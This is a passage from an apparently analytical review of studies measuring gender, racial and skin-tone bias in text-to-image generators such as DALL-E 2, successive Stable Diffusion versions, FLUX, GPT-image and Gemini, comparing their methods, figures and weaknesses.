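A generator could draw equal numbers of men and women in a job and still portray them differently. Researchers call this "presentational bias" and call skewed numbers "representational bias". *Smiling Women Pitching Down* tested DALL-E 2 for both. The model drew more women than men smiling and with their heads tipped down, particularly in jobs that women mostly hold. This difference was again larger than in Google Images.

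Zhou and colleagues found that in pictures from all three of their tools, women looked younger and happier and smiled more, according to Face++, while men looked older and had more neutral or angry expressions. They argue that this could make women seem more submissive and less competent, citing psychological research in which people judged unsmiling faces to be more dominant. They did not show the generated pictures to viewers, so the effect is a prediction. Face++ was also used to classify both gender and smiling, so the difference in smiling would be exaggerated if the software tended to classify smiling faces as female.

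García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro describe DALL-E Mini's secretaries and schoolteachers as young women and its politicians and religious leaders as middle-aged or elderly men. The age pattern was similar in DALL-E 2, where at least 96% of receptionists and nurses looked 18 to 40 and at least 78% of chief executives looked 40 to 60.

A later, stricter study supports the findings about posture and expression. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) fixed their analysis plan in advance and coded 1,344 pictures from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Women smiled more intensely than men and tilted their heads further to the side, and their faces took up less of the picture. These differences varied considerably in size between tools. The prompts described a "person", a "competent person" or a "warm person" rather than a job, so the pattern isn't limited to occupations.

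### Measuring variety without labels

Every audit so far depends on labels for perceived gender or race. Luccioni and colleagues object that fixed categories hide the variety within a group, so they sorted the pictures by visual similarity and measured how widely each generator's pictures spread across the resulting clusters.

The audit began with a reference set of pictures of people "at work", made from 68 prompts that combined four options for gender (woman, man, non-binary person, or just "person") with 17 for ethnicity, one of which left it unstated. Each of the three generators produced ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 2,040. BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, converted each picture into a list of numbers while processing a question about the person's appearance. A clustering algorithm then used these numbers to divide the pictures into 12 groups of similar-looking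 people.

Next, Luccioni and colleagues generated 210 pictures of each job with each generator and assigned every picture to one of the 12 clusters. The clusters have no names, but the reference prompts suggest what each contains. In the largest cluster, for example, 56% of the reference pictures came from prompts with the word "man", and most of the others came from prompts that specified no gender. The ethnicity in these prompts was mostly "White", "Caucasian" or unspecified.

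They measured variety as entropy, a standard measure of how evenly things are spread across categories:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₂ log₂ p₁₂)

Here p₁ is the fraction of pictures in the first cluster, p₂ the fraction in the second, and so on. The result, in bits, is 0 if all the pictures fall in one cluster and about 3.58 if they are spread evenly across all 12. Raising 2 to the power H gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally used clusters that would have the same entropy.

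DALL-E 2's job pictures fell into 12 clusters with an entropy of 1.36 bits, equivalent to about 2.6 equally used clusters. The largest cluster had 74% of the pictures and contributes −0.74 × log₂ 0.74 = 0.32 bits. The second-largest had 13.1% and contributes 0.38 bits, and the other ten together add about 0.66.

| Generator | Entropy, job prompts | Equivalent clusters | Entropy, reference prompts | Equivalent clusters |
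|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.30 | 4.9 | 3.40 | 10.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 1.86 | 3.6 | 3.43 | 10.8 |
| DALL-E 2 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 3.35 | 10.2 |

All three generators produced a similarly wide range of people when prompts named genders and ethnicities. The range narrowed when prompts named only a job, most of all for DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion 2 produced less varied images than its predecessor. The generators' ranking by diversity stayed the same when Luccioni and colleagues used 48 clusters instead of 12, and when they replaced BLIP with CLIP, although CLIP made the differences smaller.

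The scores pool the pictures of every job, so occupational sorting raises them. A generator that drew all engineers as similar-looking men and all nurses as similar-looking women would score 0 for each job on its own, but 1 bit, or two equally used clusters, across both jobs.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 95% of the images of receptionists and 94% of those of nutritionists fell in a single cluster of mostly women. This made these two of the model's least varied jobs but increased its variety overall. DALL-E 2 drew men for nearly all of its least varied jobs. All 210 of its images of truck drivers fell in the cluster of mostly white men, as did 98% of its images of chief executives.

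Entropy also doesn't show what kind of variety a set of images has. Nursing was among DALL-E 2's 20 most varied jobs, at 1.56 bits, although automatic captions described all the nurses as women. The variety must have come from something other than gender, such as ethnicity or age.

The clusters are another source of uncertainty. The cluster most associated with Black women contained 0.1% of DALL-E 2's job pictures, compared with 3.9% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's. But DALL-E 2 made only 13% of that cluster's reference pictures, though it made a third of the whole reference set. Many of its reference pictures of Black women were evidently in other clusters, perhaps because its visual style was different, so the 0.1% is probably too low.

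To compare the results with the workforce, Luccioni and colleagues divided the reference pictures into 24 clusters. They also ranked the jobs by the percentage of workers who are women and split them into five equal groups. The last three columns give the percentage of pictures in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

| Jobs, by share of women employed | Women in workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
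|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce's share of women in jobs dominated by either men or women, but showed too few women in more mixed jobs. DALL-E 2 was closer to a male default, showing very few women even in jobs that employ men and women about equally, and far too few in jobs that women dominate.

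Black workers made up 4.7% of the workforce in the fifth of jobs where their share was lowest and 22.1% in the fifth where it was highest. Between those two groups, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in clusters associated with "Black" prompts rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, while DALL-E 2's share stayed between 3% and 6% across all five groups. At least by this measure, DALL-E 2's images hardly varied with the actual racial makeup of a job's workforce.

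### DALL-E Mini's patterns in the newer tools

More realistic image generators still showed many occupations as almost entirely one gender, especially DALL-E 2. Luccioni and colleagues publish the percentage of captions that mention a woman or a man for 150 job titles, a few of them gendered words such as "waitress". For 94 of the titles (63%), at least 95% of these captions for DALL-E 2's images mention the same gender. The same is true of 60 titles (40%) for Stable Diffusion 2 and 53 (35%) for Stable Diffusion 1.4. DALL-E 2's 63% is close to the 59% in García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro's audit of DALL-E Mini, but their list favoured stereotyped jobs, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

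The balance between men's jobs and women's jobs varied by tool. Of DALL-E 2's 94 near-uniform titles, 86 were male and 8 female. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had 37 male and 16 female, a split closer to the one García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro's audit found for DALL-E Mini. Women make up 92% of hairdressers in the workforce, and captions described 94% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's hairdressers as women but only 12.5% of DALL-E 2's. The captioning program makes mistakes, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

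The audits differ on which tool drew the fewest women. Luccioni and colleagues found that women accounted for 20% of the gendered captions for DALL-E 2, compared with 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Zhou and colleagues found more women in DALL-E 2's pictures than in those from Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. Zhou and colleagues used a different list of jobs and plural titles, such as "dishwashers", which could produce groups of people. DALL-E 2 was also a closed service that could change between audits, and Luccioni and colleagues could not tell how far a diversity measure that OpenAI announced in July 2022 affected their pictures. Neither ranking reliably shows that one tool is fairer than another.

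White people remained the default in the main models, and Black people were scarce in nearly every test. DALL-E Mini's job pictures had shown almost only white people, but later models did so less consistently. The exceptions included the childcare workers and housekeepers in Naik and Nushi's audit and the mostly Asian faces from Realistic Vision.

Retraining Stable Diffusion could also raise the share of pictures associated with women while lowering the share associated with Black people. Luccioni and colleagues ran their test on several popular versions of the model, including DreamShaper and one release of Realistic Vision, both retrained. Averaged over the five groups of jobs, 36% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures fell in clusters associated with women and 10% in clusters associated with Black people. The figures were about 48% and 5% for Realistic Vision, and 59% and just over 1% for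 DreamShaper.

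## The same occupation test run on successive open models

The audits from 2022 to 2024 used different jobs, prompts and labelling methods, so comparing them cannot show how a generator changed from one version to the next. Gupta and Brown ran the same test on four versions of Stable Diffusion: 1.5 and 2.1 (both 2022), SDXL (2023) and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024). Researchers can download all four and run them with fixed settings.

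The test covered 20 jobs, ten traditionally dominated by men and ten by women. For each job, every version made 20 images with each of five gender-neutral wordings, or 8,000 images in total. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise, for every version and job.

### Fewer men, but a similar stereotype score

| Version | Men, all jobs | Men, mostly male jobs | Men, mostly female jobs | Average stereotype score |
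|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 94% | 60% | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 96% | 59% | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 96% | 66% | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 95% | 45% | 29.1 |

Gupta and Brown give the share of men in mostly female jobs only for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The other figures in the two middle columns follow from their totals, amplification gaps and workforce data.

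The share of men hardly changed from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1, rose by about four points in SDXL and fell by eleven in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Each version made 2,000 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about two points. Chance could therefore explain the difference between the two oldest versions, but not the later changes.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated the fewest men, but its stereotype score, which counts a skew toward either gender equally, is almost the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5's. In the ten mostly male jobs, every version generated about 95% men, about 45 points from an even split. In the ten mostly female jobs, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated more women than men in seven, compared with two to four for the earlier versions. But the average distance from an even split in these ten jobs only fell from about 14 points in the oldest version to 13 in the newest,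 because the typical job went from too many men to too many women.

The male default weakened while occupational sorting became stronger. The share of men was 34 percentage points higher in the mostly male jobs than in the mostly female ones in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 50 points higher in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That gap is about 61 points in the US workforce, so the newest version reflects the real division of labour more closely, but it is no closer to showing equal numbers of men and women in each job.

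Teachers and social workers account for about half of the drop in the share of men between the oldest and newest versions. In images from the three older versions, 76% to 83% of teachers and 71% to 80% of social workers were men. In the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, both shares were 45%, still well above the workforce figures of 26% for teachers and 18% for social workers. The share of men among pilots rose, from between 80% and 88% in the older versions to 98% in the newest. Women make up 9% of real pilots, so the older versions drew too many women and the newest drew too few.

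Men made up 82% to 99% of the scientists in all four versions, compared with 52% of the workforce category that Gupta and Brown chose, which includes physicists and psychologists. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium made 100 pictures each of programmers, construction workers and firefighters, and the software still labelled all 300 as men.

Gupta and Brown use the term "deployment gap" for a widely used version that is more biased than both its predecessor and its successor. Their example is SDXL, which many people still used after Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out.

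### Weaknesses of the test

Gupta and Brown ran all four versions at 512 by 512 pixels on a consumer graphics card. That is the normal size for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium normally make pictures of 1,024 by 1,024. Models often produce worse pictures below their normal size, and poorly drawn faces are harder to label, so this setting could partly explain SDXL's high share of men. They also used a guidance weight of 7.5 for every version, although the recommended weight differs by version.

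One program, DeepFace, assigned the gender labels. One of the two researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with 48 of its labels. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. About three-quarters of all the pictures were labelled as men, so the sample probably contained only about a dozen labelled as women. That is too few to estimate reliably how often DeepFace mistakes a woman for a man, an error that would exaggerate the male default.

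Gupta and Brown report that DeepFace found a face in every picture. But they had switched off the setting that makes the program stop when it finds no face. With that setting off, if DeepFace finds no face, it treats the whole picture as one and labels it.

The finding that newer versions are more sensitive to wording is also uncertain, because much of the measured sensitivity is probably sampling noise. The standard deviation of the male percentage across the five wordings rose from an average of 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But with 20 pictures per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job drawn as half men, and about 5 for one drawn as 95% men. Sampling noise would also help explain why mostly female jobs, which the models drew closer to an even split, appeared more sensitive than mostly male ones.

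### Race across the four versions

DeepFace labelled 56.7% of the figures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as white, 57.1% from 2.1, 60.7% from SDXL and 62.0% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The rise is small but larger than chance would explain. The share of men fell by eleven percentage points between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but racial variety did not increase.

Across all four versions, 59.1% of the figures were white, about 16% Asian, 9.7% Black, 8.9% Middle Eastern, 6.0% Latino and 0.7% Indian. Breuer and Keil found far less variety in DALL-E Mini's pictures, only 4% of which showed people of colour. Part of the difference could come from the categories, since some labellers would count Middle Eastern and Latino figures as white. Counting both groups as white would raise the white share to 74%, which is still well short of uniform.

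The white share also varied by job. It was lowest for social workers (46.8%), construction workers (49.5%) and mechanics (50.2%), and highest for judges (68.8%) and librarians (67.2%). The share for engineers was also low (50.5%), mainly because DeepFace labelled more people in technical jobs as Asian.

The racial figures are weaker evidence than the gender results. Gupta and Brown's check of 50 pictures covered only gender, and they did not compare the racial shares with the racial makeup of each job's workforce. Broad racial categories also cannot show how much skin tone varies within each group.

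### A small comparison with GPT-image-1

Gupta and Brown also tested GPT-image-1, a commercial OpenAI model, on five jobs. They made 20 pictures of each with a single wording.

| Job | Men, four Stable Diffusion versions | Men, GPT-image-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 97–100% | 80% |
| Construction worker | 97–100% | 100% |
| Firefighter | 94–100% | 70% |
| Cleaner | 80–92% | 65% |
| Nurse | 35–42% | 35% |

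GPT-image-1 drew men in 70% of these pictures, compared with 84% for the Stable Diffusion versions. (Gupta and Brown's text gives 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 pictures.) The result for programmers is unlikely to be due to chance, because a generator that drew women 3% of the time would draw four or more women in fewer than one in 300 sets of 20 pictures.

However, the comparison as a whole favours GPT-image-1. Gupta and Brown say they chose the five most stereotyped jobs after seeing the Stable Diffusion results. A different model would probably look better on jobs chosen because the Stable Diffusion models did badly on them, even if it were just as biased overall. GPT-image-1 also made larger pictures, which could have changed how DeepFace labelled them.

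### Hundreds of occupations on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

A list of 20 jobs is too short to show how common uniform output is. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used 3,217 prompts and made 200 pictures per prompt with each of five open models. The models were Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 3.5 Medium and 3.5 Large, and two versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX. The prompts described everyday activities, places, objects and 575 occupations. The occupations were a complete list from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they were not selected for being stereotyped.

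Software made a separate crop of each person in a picture, and a visual question-answering model labelled each crop as female, male or unclear. Cropping makes it harder for the model to infer gender from a background such as a building site or hospital ward. The model matched human labels on 228 of 229 test images. Girrbach and colleagues discarded pictures that showed both men and women, and kept 92% to 97% of the occupation pictures.

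They then plotted how many prompts produced each percentage of women, the most direct test of uniform output. They describe the results for occupations as "highly polarized", with most jobs producing only men and comparatively few producing mostly women. They do not say how many jobs fell near 0% or 100%. On average across groups of similar jobs, women appeared in about 0% of pictures of installers, 1% of construction and rail workers, 90% of veterinary workers and 96% of nursing staff.

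With 200 pictures per prompt, an all-male set means the model probably shows women less than 2% of the time for that prompt. DALL-E Mini's sets of nine allowed only a much looser limit.

The same models produced a much more even mix of men and women for prompts such as "a person and a pillow". Most objects had a female share in the middle of the range, with a peak around 40%, and few produced only men or only women. These models can therefore draw both genders for the same prompt, but job titles are among the prompts that most often produce only one. DALL-E Mini's uniformity may have been more general, since Alfano and colleagues found it in short prompts that named no job.

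Girrbach and colleagues had workforce figures for 365 of the occupations. Men are the majority in 187 of these and women in 178. The table shows how often each model exaggerated the real majority.

| Model | Mostly male jobs drawn with even more men | Mostly female jobs drawn with even more women |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 86% | 61% |
| FLUX Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
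| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models exaggerated the male majority in most of the male-dominated jobs. In female-dominated jobs, the two medium-sized Stable Diffusion models more often drew too few women than too many. Gupta and Brown found the same combination in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with exaggerated majorities and a weaker tendency to default to men. The two medium-sized models have almost the same results, so the update from 3 to 3.5 made little difference. Girrbach and colleagues also found that larger models were not noticeably less biased.

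FLUX Schnell exaggerated the majority most often, even though it ran with guidance switched off, so this kind of bias does not require a high guidance weight. But Schnell is a faster model made by distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, so it may have picked up the effects of guidance during training.

The two studies disagree about nurses. Gupta and Brown found women in 58% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's pictures of nurses. Girrbach and colleagues found women in 96% of pictures for nursing jobs, averaged over five models, so Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's share must have been at least about 80%, even if the other four drew only women. Differences in picture size, wording or labelling could have caused the gap. Naik and Nushi's crowd workers had also labelled nearly all the nurses from an early Stable Diffusion version as women, while Gupta and Brown's figure for version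 1.5 is 65%. Gupta and Brown's test probably overstates how often these models draw men in mostly female jobs. It is better evidence of change between versions, though labelling errors could vary with the quality of the pictures.

### Other comparisons from 2026

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) gave the same prompts for 151 occupations to five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5. It measures gender bias by the average stereotype score, on a scale from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 50. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381, slightly worse than the 0.362 that an earlier benchmark, DALL-Eval, recorded for an older version of Stable Diffusion.

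This agrees with Gupta and Brown's finding that the newest version was about as far from balance as the oldest, but the comparison is rough because DALL-Eval was a separate study and Klassert and colleagues made only four pictures per prompt. Small sets raise the score by chance. With four pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.19 if the score is calculated one prompt at a time.

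In Klassert and colleagues' test, software labelled 68% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's faces as white when the prompts were in English, fairly close to Gupta and Brown's 62%. The figure was 87% for FLUX.1-dev and 91% for Playground v2.5. With German prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's share rose to 97%, which an audit in English alone would have missed.

FLUX.1-dev generated roughly equal numbers of men and women in this test, while Girrbach and colleagues found that FLUX generated many more men. The two studies used different lists of jobs, and Klassert and colleagues asked for photos of faces instead of people working. The overall share of men in one study therefore can't be assumed to hold in the other, even for the same model.

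In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 179 occupations, as well as on personality traits and social relationships. SDXL scored 89.3 out of 100 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 86.6, where a higher score means less bias. Gupta and Brown had ranked these two models in the opposite order. But Luo and colleagues combined sex, race and age in one score, so SDXL could do better overall and still draw more men in occupations than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

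Their scale also makes large biases look small. For each characteristic, they compare the generated shares with the real ones using

score = ½ × (cosine similarity + 1)

where cosine similarity is 1 if the two sets of shares match. If a job employs equal numbers of men and women and the model draws only men, the cosine similarity is 0.71 and the score for sex is still 0.85, or 85 out of 100. A difference of less than three points between two models is therefore hard to interpret. Nor did the scores rise steadily with newer releases, since PixArt-Σ and Playground 2.5, both from 2024, scored below Stable Diffusion 1.5.

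Luo and colleagues found that the newer models were relatively balanced by gender but still lacked racial variety. For the prompt "an attractive person", 90% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated were women and 79% were white. For SDXL, the figures were 69% and 95%, and PixArt-Σ generated only white people. This is another case in which gender became more balanced while race became more uniform, although the prompt was not about jobs.

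Two further comparisons cover more recent models, but neither measures who the models draw in different jobs. *EmergencyBias* (2026) gave seven models the same prompts for emergency scenes. The person in danger was usually a man, and so was the nearest bystander. The two open models had the highest overall bias scores, 36.7 for FLUX.1-dev and 37.1 for the newer Qwen-Image-2512. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 generators from 2022 to 2026, but it rated how attractive the faces were and did not report which genders or races the models drew by default.

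### Less biased pictures of objects

*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) examined 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. It found that foundation (general-purpose) models were becoming less biased, while models specialised in art and animation were becoming more biased. This conclusion seems to contradict the occupation tests.

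By bias, however, they meant something different. Each model made three pictures of each of 100 randomly chosen objects. Software described the pictures in words, and Vice and colleagues used three measures:

- Distribution bias concerns objects that the prompt did not request. A model does badly if the same few extras keep appearing.
- Hallucination is the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture. If the prompt asks for an apple, an added tree counts against the model, and so does a missing apple.
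- The miss rate is how often an image classifier fails to recognise the requested object.

They combined these into one score, in which a lower number means less bias:

score = −[ln(D) + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

D is the distribution measure, which is higher when the extra objects are more evenly spread. H is hallucination and M is the miss rate. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, D was 11.73, H was 0.562 and M was 0, which gives −(2.46 − 0.83 + 0), or about −1.64. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored −1.94.

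This calculation does not use the gender or race of the people in a picture. Vice and colleagues even removed common colour words, including "black", "white" and "brown", from the descriptions. A model could improve its score by adding fewer stray objects to pictures of apples and still draw every firefighter as a man, so their results do not conflict with those of Gupta and Brown or Girrbach and colleagues.

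The improvement in foundation models also depends on how Vice and colleagues classified and dated the models. SDXL scored −1.45, worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, but they classified it as a photorealism model, so it does not count in the foundation trend. They date Stable Diffusion 1.5 to its re-upload in September 2024 rather than its release in 2022. Its score of −1.50 is slightly worse than the foundation average, so correcting the date would probably make the improvement look a little stronger.

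## Measurements of skin tone and how much it varies

The same racial label can cover a range of skin tones. Figures labelled as white, for example, can range from very pale to olive. Some researchers therefore measure skin colour directly from the pixels, which gives a number on a continuous scale and avoids having to decide which race a generated figure appears to be.

### From pixels to a skin tone

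Several studies of generated images build on a method that Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, developed for photographs. Software first finds the pixels that show skin, leaving out eyes, hair and clothing. It then converts their red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to the human eye. CIELAB describes a colour with three numbers:

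- L is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white).
- a runs from green (negative) to red (positive).
- b runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

Next, the program sorts the skin pixels into five clusters of similar colour. It discards the two darkest clusters, which often contain shadows or facial hair, and averages the other three to get one skin colour for the whole picture.

Thong and colleagues summarise this colour by its lightness and its hue angle:

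hue angle = arctan(b / a)

A hue angle of 0° is pure red and 90° is pure yellow. Under this measure, skin counts as light if its lightness (L) is above 60, and as yellow rather than red if its hue angle is above 55°.

Delta E measures how different two colours look. In its original form, it is the straight-line distance between them in CIELAB:

Delta E = √((difference in L)² + (difference in a)² + (difference in b)²)

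*Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed instrument measurements from about 2,100 people. The Caucasian group had an average L of 61.2, a of 11.0 and b of 14.7, which gives a hue angle of about 53°. The Chinese group's average differed from the Caucasian average by only 2.6 Delta E, while the African group's differed by 21.6, almost entirely in lightness. Studies of generated images mostly use a newer version of the Delta E formula, which adjusts for the eye's uneven sensitivity to different colours.

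### Skin tone, race and lighting

Skin tone is a poor guide to race. In Lu and colleagues' data, the Japanese group had lighter skin on average than the Caucasian group. For a typical pair of the eight groups, 89% of the colour samples from one group had a match in the other that most people could not tell apart. The samples came from ten parts of the body, including palms, so faces alone would probably overlap less. A generator that drew only light-skinned East Asian people could therefore score about the same on lightness as one that drew only white people.

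Measuring skin tone lets researchers avoid judging race by appearance, which people often do differently. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had two researchers and an AI model label 300 generated faces by perceived race. The two researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.79. But when the AI model's labels were included, the kappa for who looked Hispanic was only 0.46.

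Lighting is the main source of error, because the colour of a pixel depends on both the skin and the light. When Thong and colleagues used software to relight a face, its lightness changed by up to 6 points while the hue angle stayed stable. Coloured light, make-up and flushed cheeks can still shift the hue.

Correcting for lighting can also remove real differences. For *Skin Tone Estimation under Diverse Lighting Conditions*, Mbatha, Booysen and Theart (2024) photographed 285 people under 15 kinds of lighting and trained a neural network to place them on the Monk scale, which has ten shades from light to dark. The network came within half a shade for 58.1% of test pictures. After a standard automatic colour correction, this fell to 55.1%. Mbatha and colleagues could check their estimates against real people, which is impossible for generated figures because they have no true skin colour.

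### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) applied Thong and colleagues' method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL (SDXL). They used 93 stigmatised identities from earlier psychological research, such as having psoriasis, being homeless or being Muslim. Each version made 50 pictures per identity, plus 50 of "a person" with no identity given, for about 14,000 pictures. Every prompt specified daylight and a neutral background, but Wilson and colleagues did not correct for lighting afterwards.

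| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lightness | 66.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| Average hue angle | 41.7° | 44.3° | 51.6° |
| Standard deviation of lightness | 10.9 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Standard deviation of hue angle | 13.5° | 13.8° | 7.3° |
| Average Delta E within a prompt, 93 identities | 8.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Average Delta E within a prompt, "a person" | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |

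The last two rows show how far a typical picture's skin colour is from the average for its prompt, so a lower number means the skin colours are more alike.

Wilson and colleagues report that SDXL's skin tones are 13.53% darker than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with average lightness falling from 66.5 to 57.5. They also report "approximately 30% less variability", based on the standard deviations across all prompts together. This is a loose summary, since the standard deviation of lightness fell by 25% and that of hue by 46%. For the seven prompts that named an ethnicity, SDXL's skin tones were 21.36% darker, and the average Delta E within a prompt was 29.81% lower.

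The fall in hue variation could partly reflect more consistent lighting. Wilson and colleagues compared the generated pictures with three collections of real photographs. The standard deviation of the hue angle was 13.6° and 16.7° in two collections of online photos, taken in all kinds of light, but only 5.4° in the Chicago Face Database, whose photos were taken in a controlled setting. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the database's small size explains its low figure, but a smaller sample does not systematically lower a standard deviation. SDXL's hue variation would also have fallen if its portraits were lit more consistently. Lighting is harder to accept as the explanation for the lightness result, because SDXL's spread in lightness was 19% smaller than even the Chicago database's.

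### Darker on average but more alike

The people an image generator draws can become darker-skinned on average while varying less in skin tone. Suppose one model draws five people with lightness values of 80, 75, 70, 60 and 45, and a newer one draws five with values of 60, 59, 58, 57 and 56. The average falls from 66 to 58, so the newer model's people are darker on average. But they all have almost the same skin tone, and none is as dark as the older model's darkest person or as light as its lightest.

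Results for the prompt "a person" changed in a similar way. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, average lightness fell from 66.8 to 58.3, and average Delta E fell by 40%.

Average skin lightness also differed more between prompts in SDXL. Wilson and colleagues sorted the identities into the 12 groups used in an earlier study, such as disability, religion and drug use. The groups' average lightness ranged from 61 to 70 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but from 38 to 63 in SDXL. The lowest SDXL average was for people described as working class or poor, down from 61 in version 1.5. For Black or African American people, average lightness fell from 46 in version 2.1 to 33 in SDXL.

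This resembles occupational sorting because each prompt produced a narrower range of people while the differences between prompts grew. SDXL moved away from the light-skinned default partly by tying dark skin more closely to particular groups, including poor people.

SDXL's pictures had higher fidelity but less variety in skin tone than those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Wilson and colleagues cite tests by SDXL's developers in which people preferred its pictures in 37% of cases and those from version 2.1 in 7%.

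Wilson and colleagues also describe the loss of variety by what viewers would notice, treating a Delta E of 5 or less as hard to see. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 31% of the pictures of stigmatised people were that close to their prompt's average, compared with 67% in SDXL. This threshold is probably too high. Lu and colleagues cite research in which half of observers could see a difference of about 1.1 on lighter skin and 1.6 on darker skin, measured with the older formula. Two pictures that each differ from the average by 5 can also differ from each other by 10. The people in SDXL's pictures were clearly more alike, but viewers could probably still see differences between many of them.

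The evidence that SDXL makes stigmatised people look more alike than people in general is weak. Wilson and colleagues found that 65% of its pictures of stigmatised people were closer to their prompt's average than the typical picture of "a person" was to its own. (Their abstract gives 60.29%, the figure for version 2.1.) But the figure was also 60% for version 1.5, whose pictures of stigmatised people varied slightly more on average than its pictures of "a person". Both can be true because a few pictures with very different skin tones can raise the average distance while most pictures stay below it.

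Gupta and Brown's race labels moved slightly in the other direction, from 57% white in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 61% in SDXL. The two results are compatible because the prompts differed and people who look white can have lighter or darker skin.

Wilson and colleagues show that a newer and more realistic model can produce a narrower range of skin tones than its predecessors. They did not test DALL-E Mini, so their results can't show whether SDXL's skin tones vary more or less than DALL-E Mini's. They also did not use a standard list of jobs, and their three prompts about work included broad descriptions such as working in a manual industry. SDXL's average lightness for these prompts was 59.6, close to its figure for "a person".

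### "A person" in Gemini and GPT

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they were in January 2026. He used four prompts that named no job, gender or race, and made 400 pictures per prompt with each generator, or 3,200 in total. He used DeepFace to label perceived gender and race.

Balestri corrected for lighting before measuring skin tone. His program evened out the contrast and then adjusted the colours so that the brightest part of the background looked white. This can reduce the effect of warm light, but it can also distort the measurement if the background really is coloured. The program then matched each face to the nearest shade on several scales, including the Monk scale, which Google released with the sociologist Ellis Monk. A higher Monk number means darker skin.

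| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT | Average Monk shade, Gemini | Average Monk shade, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Gemini drew mostly women for every prompt. GPT drew 70.6% men overall, but its results depended heavily on the wording. It drew almost only men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone". DALL-E Mini had shown similar reversals, such as drawing only men for "holy person" and only women for "holy people".

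DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's figures and 96.9% of GPT's as white, or 96.4% overall. It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 figures as Black or Asian. It labelled 38 of GPT's figures as Black and 6 as Asian.

The two generators differed more in skin tone. Balestri also used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and originally measured how easily skin burns or tans. About 92% of GPT's figures fell into the two lightest types, compared with 55% of Gemini's. The three darkest types accounted for about 0.3% of GPT's figures and 15% of Gemini's.

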